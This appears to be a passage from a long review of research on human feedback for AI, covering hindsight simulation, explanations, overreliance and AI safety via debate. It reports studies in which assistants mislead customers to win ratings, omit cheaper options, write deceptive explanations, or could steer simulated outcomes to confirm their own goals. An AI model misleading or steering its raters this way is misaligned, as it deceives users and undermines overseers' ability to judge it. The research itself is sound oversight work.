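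People joined the study only after the assistants were finished. Each of 200 participants received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the two assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate judgments | Assistant trained with hindsight |
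|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who relied on the first ratings would have thought the two assistants were equally good, although one was much worse. After people saw the consequences, their ratings held steady if the advice had been honest and fell by more than a point if it had not. This suggests that an immediate rating is least trustworthy when the assistant has misled the person giving it.

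However, the researchers told participants what to want, so anyone who learned that the television lacked 8K knew that the advice had been bad. No outcome settles the question about the 2% risk in the same way. A rater might read that a patient who wasn't told developed the complication and later discovered that the assistant had known about the risk. She might instead read that a patient who was told slept badly for three weeks and recovered fully. Both stories are realistic, and they favour opposite answers. Liang and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to rate the same conversation again days later, so the study doesn't show whether hindsight improves test-retest stability.

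### Who writes the outcome

Chance also matters far more in medicine than in the imaginary shops, where a television either had 8K or did not. Suppose the display draws one future at random for each rater, with a 2% chance of the complication, and every rater prefers silence if the patient recovers and disclosure if the complication occurs. Then about 98% of raters will favour silence, however severe the complication, because choosing between two replies shows which one a rater prefers but not how strongly. A fairer display would show what happens to a hundred patients under each reply, including the two who develop the complication.

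Someone must also decide how far into the future the simulation runs. Liang and colleagues prove that ranking assistants by a long enough simulation is almost as accurate as ranking them by the full future. If the simulation covers N steps and each step of delay multiplies the importance of an outcome by γ, stopping early changes the difference in value between two assistants by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r₁ − r₀)/(1 − γ), where r₁ and r₀ are the best and worst possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the difference can be as large as 20, and the possible error is about 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. A simulation that stops when the patient leaves hospital calm, a year before the complication usually appears, could easily make the wrong reply look better.

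Omissions from the display can also mislead raters. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. An evaluator who learned only that the dishwasher had adjustable racks would be satisfied, unaware of the cheaper model. Similarly, a rater who reads only about patients who were told of the risk cannot judge whether not telling them would have been kinder.

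Liang and colleagues' main defence against steering is that the simulator need not see the assistant's words, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting them. They also tried using the assistant's own, weaker model as the simulator. The benefit to customers fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71. This is good evidence that the method tolerates accidental errors, at least where the simulator can draw on a list of product features. It is much weaker evidence for cases where the simulator has to invent how a frightened patient feels.

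A simulator kept separate from the conversation can still be biased. A hospital afraid of lawsuits could commission simulations in which uninformed patients are always furious. If the medical assistant's own model writes the simulations and has learned to relieve worry, it might emphasize the suffering that bad news causes. The rater's answer would then confirm the goal of relieving worry, which was the goal in doubt.

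People can be influenced by material with even less substance than a simulated patient. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants received a baseless assessment of their morality, supposedly from an AI system, and this affected their later decisions about which patients should get a kidney. The evidence is indirect, because participants saw an assessment of themselves rather than the consequences of their answers. But a developer should expect a detailed and official-looking account of the future to have some influence even if it is inaccurate. The developer could measure that influence, as with explanations, by comparing raters who saw simulations from opposing writers.

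### What the answer will change elsewhere

Economists have studied what happens when people believe their answers will affect a real decision. They call a survey consequential if respondents care about the outcome and think their answers might influence it. The vaccine surveys showed how easily people overstate what they would pay, possibly because overstating has no consequences for them.

Suppose a voter faces a single yes-or-no vote on a project. Let U₁ be the project's value to her after subtracting her share of the cost, and U₀ the value of leaving things as they are. If voting "yes" instead of "no" raises the probability of the project by ΔP, it is worth ΔP × (U₁ − U₀) to her. As long as ΔP is above zero, however small, she does best by voting for what she prefers. If ΔP is zero, both votes are worth the same to her, and she has no reason to think carefully or tell the truth.

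In *Truth in Consequentiality* (2012), Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau tested how much real consequences affect people's votes. In their study, 220 people in Quebec each voted on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. In three groups, the votes could lead to real planting and payments, and three plantings took place. The fourth group answered a survey and heard only that policymakers would receive the results. For a typical project, average willingness to pay was about $45 in the real-payment group with the clearest voting rule and $60 in the survey group.

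In the survey group, 30 of 55 people thought the authorities would give their answers at least moderate weight. When Vossler and colleagues counted only these people, the survey results no longer differed significantly from the real ones. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. The researchers also did not assign beliefs at random, so people who trust the authorities to listen may also answer more carefully.

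People in the experiment may also have answered more consistently under the clearest rule than in the survey. The estimated spread in willingness to pay that was not explained by the projects' features or the voters' circumstances was about 50% larger in the survey. This spread combines real differences between people with erratic answering, but random assignment should have made the real differences similar in every group. Money alone does not seem to explain the gap, because the spread was also about 70% larger than under the clearest rule in another group with real payments. In that group, each "yes" vote put a coloured poker chip into a bag and one draw decided the outcome, which gave every project the same chance as the clearest rule did. Perhaps people answer more erratically when they cannot see how their answers will be used, and paid raters usually cannot.

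Telling people that they are training an AI system can change how they behave. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI proposer changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit from the training. The researchers see this as a distortion, because the system learns from behaviour that people would not otherwise show. For a clarifying question it may be an improvement, since the developer wants to know how the system should act, not what the rater would put up with.

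Participants kept behaving this way in a later session, after the researchers told them their responses would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, which would make answers stable but not carefully considered. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool adds that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

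An answer to the medical assistant's question will affect many patients besides the one described. A display could tell the rater that if she says "mention it", the assistant will also volunteer risks of one in 10,000, and will tell a man just waking from surgery that his tumour has spread. She might want the assistant to disclose the 2% risk but not to do either of these things. Vossler and colleagues show that with several questions, honest voting is guaranteed only under stricter conditions, among them that each vote affects a single policy identical to the project described. A rater's answer doesn't meet this condition, because it trains a general habit. She may say "leave it out" to prevent excessive frankness elsewhere, and the assistant would then learn not to mention the 2% risk, even if she wants it disclosed.

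The display would still be useful if the developer asked about each case separately. A rater who would disclose the 2% risk but stay silent in the recovery room shows that neither "inform fully" nor "relieve worry" describes what she wants. As with simulated outcomes, the choice of examples affects people's judgments, since a list of cruel disclosures would make almost anyone favour silence.

### Choosing a rule without knowing your own position

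A developer would often prefer to hide from the rater what an answer means for her personally. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a fair society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. He expected them to protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose whatever produced the most benefit overall.

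Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied the idea to an AI assistant in five experiments with 2,508 people. Each participant was in a group of four who earned money by harvesting trees from fields of different quality. The other three were computer players, though in most of the experiments participants believed they were human. Each participant chose a rule for the assistant, either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible by working in the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

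After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The revealing cases are people who had gained from their rule in the first round and would lose by keeping it. In the second experiment, 262 people were in this situation:

| Original choice | Kept it after choosing behind the veil | Kept it after choosing with full knowledge |
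|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

The veil was therefore associated with steadier support for only one of the two rules. Part of the difference comes from who chose each rule. Somebody who knew that she had a poor field had a selfish reason to help the worst-off, and the same selfishness would lead her to abandon the rule once she had a good field. Nobody behind the veil could choose on that basis. The veil may have kept self-interest out of the first choice without making anyone more committed to that choice. The second choice also came only minutes after the first and didn't affect anyone's pay, so it is weak evidence of whether people would keep to the rule for a month or when they had something to lose.

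The reasons people gave suggest that the veil changed how they thought. In the second experiment, the odds of mentioning fairness were 2.3 times higher behind the veil. One participant who didn't know which field they would get wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." People behind the veil who mentioned fairness also had almost five times the odds of keeping a choice that had turned against their interests. In the first experiment, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. But people gave these reasons after choosing, and some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

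The veil's effect on choices also depended on wording. In the fifth experiment, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B", though charts still showed how each rule would distribute the harvest. The veil no longer had a significant effect on which rule people chose, although people behind it still mentioned fairness more often. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need a description in words to reason well about principles. But the phrase "most disadvantaged" in the original descriptions may have encouraged people to help. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers didn't test an equally detailed but less sympathetic description.

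For the medical question, a developer could ask the rater to imagine being one of a hundred patients awaiting the operation, without knowing which one. If the display describes the patients by how the operation goes, the worst-off are the two who develop a complication that nobody warned them about, and a rater who wants to protect them will probably say "mention it". If the display instead describes the patients by temperament, the worst-off may be the one who will lie awake every night until the operation, and the same concern could lead the rater to say "leave it out".

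## A single AI explanation

A description of the patients can sway a rater towards either answer even when nobody recommends one. An AI system can also recommend an answer and explain why. This is probably the easiest aid to provide, because the assistant that asks about the 2% risk could also write the explanation for every rater within seconds.

An explanation helps when it includes a step that the rater can check. Suppose the assistant recommends leaving the risk out because the surgeon discussed it with the patient on Tuesday. The rater can open the patient's record, and if it mentions no such conversation, she has found a mistake that she would have missed if the assistant had only written "leave it out". But an explanation can also make any answer feel supported. The assistant could argue for leaving the risk out because worry slows recovery, or for including it because patients stop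 trusting a hospital that kept something from them. A rater who reads only one of these arguments can't tell how easily the assistant could have written the other. If the assistant can argue equally well for both answers, a good argument for one is no evidence that the answer is right.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe the aim as accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting advice that is right. They reviewed 22 studies of methods for getting people closer to this aim. The methods had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

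### Plain reasons and propaganda

Early results on explanations were discouraging. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that explanations in such tasks made people accept the AI's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers checked claims with the help of a language model or a search engine. The workers relied too much on the model's explanations when these were wrong. Researchers have since varied the explanations to find out what makes them help or mislead.

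Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive AI explanations were. Each of 320 participants made 20 judgments about either whether a school student had passed a class or whether a person in a US census had a high income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only this, while the rest also read GPT-4o's explanation of its prediction. For one group the researchers had asked the model simply to explain, for another to use a persuasive style, and for the last to write in the style of propaganda and logical fallacies.

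One prediction was that a 28-year-old manager earned more than $108,000 a year, although she worked only 28 hours a week. The propaganda version called her short hours "a strategic choice". The plain version stated that her hours were less than full-time, but added that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. Both versions explained away the most obvious evidence against the prediction.

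The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance, and none held as stated. They expected accuracy to fall as explanations became more persuasive, but found no significant difference between the four groups. They also expected people to follow the AI more often as persuasion increased. People followed it more often with a plain explanation than with the prediction alone, but persuasive wording didn't increase this further, and propaganda seemed to reduce the effect. Finally, they expected calibration, or how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy, to be best without persuasion, but found no evidence that the explanations affected it.

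People might become more accurate by following a mostly accurate AI more often, but the gain could be too small to detect. Suppose an explanation makes people follow the AI five percentage points more often, whether its prediction is right or wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, they gain 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points of accuracy and lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, a net gain of two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would shrink the gain further. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it than people who also saw an explanation.

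This experiment doesn't show that persuasion is harmless. Propaganda about a stranger's income is odd enough to make readers suspicious, but a more skilful text might not. In the MicroTalk experiments on labelling, workers changed their answers more than twice as often when the researchers had written the argument. Unlike the raters asked about the 2% risk, participants here also learned the right answer after every judgment, so they could notice that the AI was often wrong.

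### Explanations of wrong answers

GPT-4o was explaining predictions it had actually made. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) used explanations written to mislead. In the experiment, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also read a reason. GPT-3, an older model, had written reasons for both the right and the wrong verdict on every headline.

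Without an explanation, wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, a little under half in each case.

The paper's best-known finding is that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and it may not mean that lies are more convincing. When people already suspect that a headline is false, an honest explanation that agrees with them can change their rating only a little, while a deceptive one that contradicts them can change it a lot. It would be fairer to compare the two kinds of explanation among people who began at the middle of the scale.

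Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the AI's deceptive reason did not support its verdict than when it did. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive reason described a bus tour promoting a different campaign. A reader can see that the bus tour is not the event in the headline without looking anything up. Faulty logic did not significantly protect readers from doubting true headlines that the AI called false.

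Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not detectably protect people from deceptive AI explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. This could be overconfidence, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

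### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often overrely on AI because they decide that checking its answer isn't worth the effort. On this account, the early experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading one took about as much effort as doing the task. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

Suppose a right answer earns a rater 50 cents and the AI is wrong one time in five. If checking always reveals the right answer, it earns her an extra 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average. If checking is so hard that she would give up 15 cents to avoid it, she will accept the AI's answer. If an explanation reduces the effort to 4 cents' worth, she will check. On an easy task where checking takes only 3 cents' worth of effort, she will check anyway, and the explanation makes no difference. In general, checking is worthwhile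 if p × b > c, where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, b is the value of a right answer, and c is the effort of checking, measured in money.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but not detectably in the small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than the suggestion alone, presumably because they were hard to follow. People were also less likely to accept wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. When the part of the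 route beyond the wall appeared in blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the researchers made sure that every wrong explanation contained a visible error. A language model's wrong explanation might not contain one. GPT-4o's reasons for its income predictions mostly interpreted facts already in the table, so checking them took about as much thought as judging the case directly.

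The cost account also implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as AI improves. If the AI in the example were wrong only one time in 20, checking would be worth 2.5 cents, so the rater would no longer spend 4 cents' worth of effort on it, and most of her remaining mistakes would be errors the AI had made.

How easily the rater can check the medical assistant's explanation depends on the kind of reason it gives. She can check in a minute whether the surgeon discussed the risk on Tuesday. She would have to read medical research to check whether worry slows recovery. If the assistant writes that peace of mind matters more than a 2% risk, she can only decide whether she agrees, because there is nothing to look up.

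### Paid to check

Paying people to check should largely solve the problem if lack of effort is its only cause. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For every question, participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

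Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done just as well by accepting all its answers without any research. The list may have failed partly because it was poor, as experts thought that only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a layperson in a useful direction.

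Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in a later group who earned $15 for each right answer. By the formula above, checking an answer with a 25% chance of being wrong was worth up to $3.75 to them. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and participants may have become more confident each time they confirmed one.

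Online sources may also have misled them, since the questions GPT-4 got wrong might confuse anyone without training who searches the web. Ten people who worked without GPT-4 also averaged 73%, but two of them scored higher than all 106 who had seen its answers. Comparing a larger group without GPT-4 to people who saw its answers, on the questions it got wrong, would help to separate the two explanations.

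In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people could question a language model freely. Unlike the advisor in consultancy, the model gave its own answer, which was right on three of the four questions each person received. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. The odds they gave the model's answer typically grew about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. When people avoided the model's mistake, they had often caught it contradicting itself, which would be harder to do with a model that makes consistent mistakes.

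Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. The model's answer swayed them less, and in an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate when the model was wrong. But they were not significantly more accurate overall, and their stated probabilities were further from the truth on average. The model was usually right, so trusting it less could also make their judgments worse.

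### Evidence without a verdict

Another remedy is to show people the evidence an AI found but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people recruited online to check the accuracy of sentences written by an AI system. A second AI system searched the web for evidence on each sentence, quoted passages, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The second system was right 88% of the time overall, and people working alone were right 75% of the time. The researchers therefore concentrated on 280 sentences it was unsure about. It was right on only about 60% of these, and people did better.

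Separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of the AI's work:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with nothing |

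Evidence alone was the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and a verdict helped more when the AI was right, but the harm when it was wrong cancelled the benefit. A confidence score did not prevent overreliance. A verdict with a score but no evidence also made people significantly less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, even though its scores on them were low. Two full accounts arguing for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because people ignored them.

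The result fits the account based on effort. Finding relevant passages is the laborious part of fact-checking. A quotation lets the rater skip that search but still leaves her to judge the claim, while a verdict lets her skip both. Quotations may also help even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, which would explain why accuracy did not fall in those cases.

The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the harder sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy overall. A developer who tests a display on new raters may therefore misjudge its effect on the same raters a few months later.

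*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested a different display on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. When the AI was unsure, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's preferred answer was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The two explanations did not measurably mislead people, but did little to help them catch the AI's mistakes.

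Even if the medical assistant withheld its verdict, it could still steer a rater by choosing which genuine quotations to show her. The AI in Google DeepMind's study had learned to find evidence that would settle whether a claim was true, so the study does not show how people respond when a system chooses evidence to support its own goal.

### When everyone reads the same explanation

Like labellers who discuss their answers, raters who all read the same explanation may agree more without being more accurate. Suppose that, without help, each rater is right on 70% of a set of hard questions, and the raters' errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the questions. Now suppose they all read an explanation from an AI that is right on 60% of these questions, and each rater follows it 85% of the time, whether it is right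 or wrong. Two raters then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the questions, but each rater's accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57%.

A majority vote would make the difference larger. A majority of five unaided raters would be right about 84% of the time, but a majority of five who had read the explanation would be right only about 59% of the time, because it would nearly always choose the AI's answer.

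A shared display does not always lead people to make the same mistakes. When Jain and colleagues collected several ratings per sentence from people who had seen only the evidence, individuals were right 75% of the time and the majority 84.5%. The majority of five fully independent raters with the same individual accuracy would be right about 90% of the time, so people who had read the same quotations still made largely different mistakes. The researchers did not report the same comparison for people who saw the verdict.

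Raters could also record an answer before they read the explanation, as participants did in the headline and confirmation-bias experiments. The developer would then have answers given without the explanation and could count how many changed after raters read it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which committing to an answer first also reduced overreliance. But there is no answer key for the 2% risk, so the developer might learn only that 30 of 100 raters switched to the assistant's recommended answer, and would still have to decide which set of answers to train on.

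## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

A rater who reads only one advisor's explanation has to notice on her own what it leaves out. A second advisor who knows as much as the first, and who wins if the first loses, has a reason to point out the omissions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using this idea to train AI systems. Two copies of a system each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. Each copy tries to be the one a human judge picks as the winner.

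### Why lying should be harder than exposing a lie

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, and a single fact that doesn't fit is enough to refute it. Suppose someone asks two systems where to go on holiday. The first recommends Alaska and the second recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. She may change her mind after each statement, but her verdict depends only on the last statement, which the other system cannot answer.

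Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but the opponent can demand separate totals for the lower and upper halves and point out which one is wrong. The system then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle a very large class of problems, including who wins many board games. They treat this as an analogy, because the proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm.

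Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with computer programs in every role. The judge, a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The dishonest program could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them. The researchers consider this restriction essential, because a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the coin.

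For debate to work, a human judge has to meet several conditions. She must give up a belief when an argument shows it is wrong. She must be able to follow the debate as a whole and check each step, even when it involves concepts she has never studied. If one side exposes a misleading statement by the other, she must hold it against the side that made it, even if she found that side's other points moving. She must weigh different kinds of evidence sensibly, even though the debate will concentrate on one. Her opinion must also settle before the end, or whoever speaks last will win. The debaters must be about equally good, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues left open whether people meet these conditions.

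### Arguments that did not help

Researchers at New York University tested debate with hard questions about long stories, most of them science fiction. The debaters know more than the judge because they have read the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each writer had up to 500 characters and selected one to three supporting passages. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer. The 194 judges, recruited on Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds to skim a story of about 5,000 words and choose between the two answers.

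On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the selected passages, and 71.7% when they had the arguments too, so the arguments gave no further improvement. Judges were slightly more likely to choose answers with longer arguments, although arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

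The two writers had not responded to each other, so the researchers added a round of replies. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave the 16 best judges from a pilot up to five minutes per decision and let them abstain. With the passages but no arguments, judges were right on 74.8% of questions and wrong on 17.5%. With arguments and replies, they were right on 72.2% and wrong on 20.7%, which is not a significant difference. When given more reason to abstain, judges did so about a fifth of the time and were wrong on 13% to 14% of questions, with or without arguments.

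### Human debaters and certified quotations

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed several things at once in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge could no longer see the story, so she relied on what the debaters told and showed her. Debaters could include short quotations, which the software highlighted to show that they matched the story word for word. The judge could ask questions after each round, and she decided when to stop. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of the university's debating team.

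Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single person argued for an assigned answer (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project, so the participants in the two conditions differed somewhat. The difference in accuracy remained barely significant after they controlled for who was judging (p = 0.049).

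Judges also gave a probability for each answer. Their score was log₂ p, where p is the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 each time they asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, while one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3. The average was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. Judges reached the right answer in about three out of four consultancies, but they lost so many points to extra rounds and misplaced confidence that they would have scored better on average by saying 50% at once.

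Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence, which an opponent would have had a strong incentive to present. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had missed important evidence. In a third of those debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, before anyone could respond. These last three shares are each based on only about two dozen mistakes.

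Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when the language model GPT-4 argued in place of people. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much text per round as people did, often repeated quotations, and argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

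### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments and another copy picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and the software again verified quotations. The researchers chose 21 judges from 30 recruits, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. In 953 judgments on 47 questions, the judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, though on a separate set of 24 questions.

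Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. Judges' confidence was informative. About 65% of judgments on finished transcripts were at least 75% confident, and 94% of those were right. Combining several judges' answers to a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Khan and colleagues could not say whether the gain came from judges making different mistakes or from some debates being better than others.

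The claim in the paper's title comes mainly from tests with AI judges. As debaters became more persuasive, the side with the right answer gained more than the side with the wrong one, and the judges became more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. There is less evidence from human judges. They did worse when two weaker models provided the debates, but those debates covered different questions, and the weaker models may have been worse at finding useful quotations.

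In the debates used to measure accuracy, each model argued against a copy of itself, so the two sides were equally skilled. Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between different models, which gives some idea of what an imbalance in skill would do. Their ratings predict that the stronger of two debaters will win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their debates, where d is the difference in ratings and each debater has the right answer half the time. GPT-4 Turbo was rated 141 and an older model, GPT-3.5, was rated −60, so GPT-4 Turbo should win about 76% of their debates. If judges responded only to the merits, it would win 50%. Even if it won every debate in which it was right, it would have to win about 52% of those in which it was wrong to reach 76%. These ratings come from AI judges, and people seem to rank debaters differently, but they show that debate can leave a judge highly persuadable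 when one side argues better.

### What separated failure from success

Too much differs between the four experiments to compare their accuracy figures directly:

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Format of the debate | Right without debate | Right with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | One argument per side | 73.3% (passages only) | 71.7% |
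| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Arguments and replies | 74.8% (passages only) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | Until the judge stops | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | Three rounds | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

The contrast arises partly because the experiments used different comparisons. In the first two, judges without arguments still had passages that opposing writers had selected. In the other two, judges without a debate had a single advisor who was wrong half the time. The passages may explain much of the judges' accuracy in all four experiments. When Khan and colleagues varied what AI judges saw, the judges did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. The researchers did not repeat this test with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a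 survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

Debate can also help more when the story is hidden, because a judge who can skim the text may learn more from it than from a few hundred characters of argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an overview from Google DeepMind, reports that when a weak AI judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly beat asking the judge directly.

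Michael and colleagues thought that letting judges ask questions had probably helped, but the later experiment found no benefit. The debaters' skill seems to matter more. Debate had an advantage when people or a more carefully optimised model argued, but not when GPT-4 argued and quoted poorly. Even then, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

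Judges' effort also varied. The Mechanical Turk workers earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for a right answer, and typically finished in under a minute. Michael and colleagues gave judges unlimited time and feedback after every debate, and Khan and colleagues' judges did five weeks of trial rounds. The judge's questions were the only one of these factors that any experiment isolated with human judges. No experiment asked a judge the same question twice, so none provides evidence about test-retest stability.

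### How one quotation can settle a dispute

One question in the two-turn experiment asked about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured a group of people. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted a passage in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The passage fits both answers, so a judge who started at 50% should have stayed there. The writer defending the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, which sounds plausible but does not come from the story.

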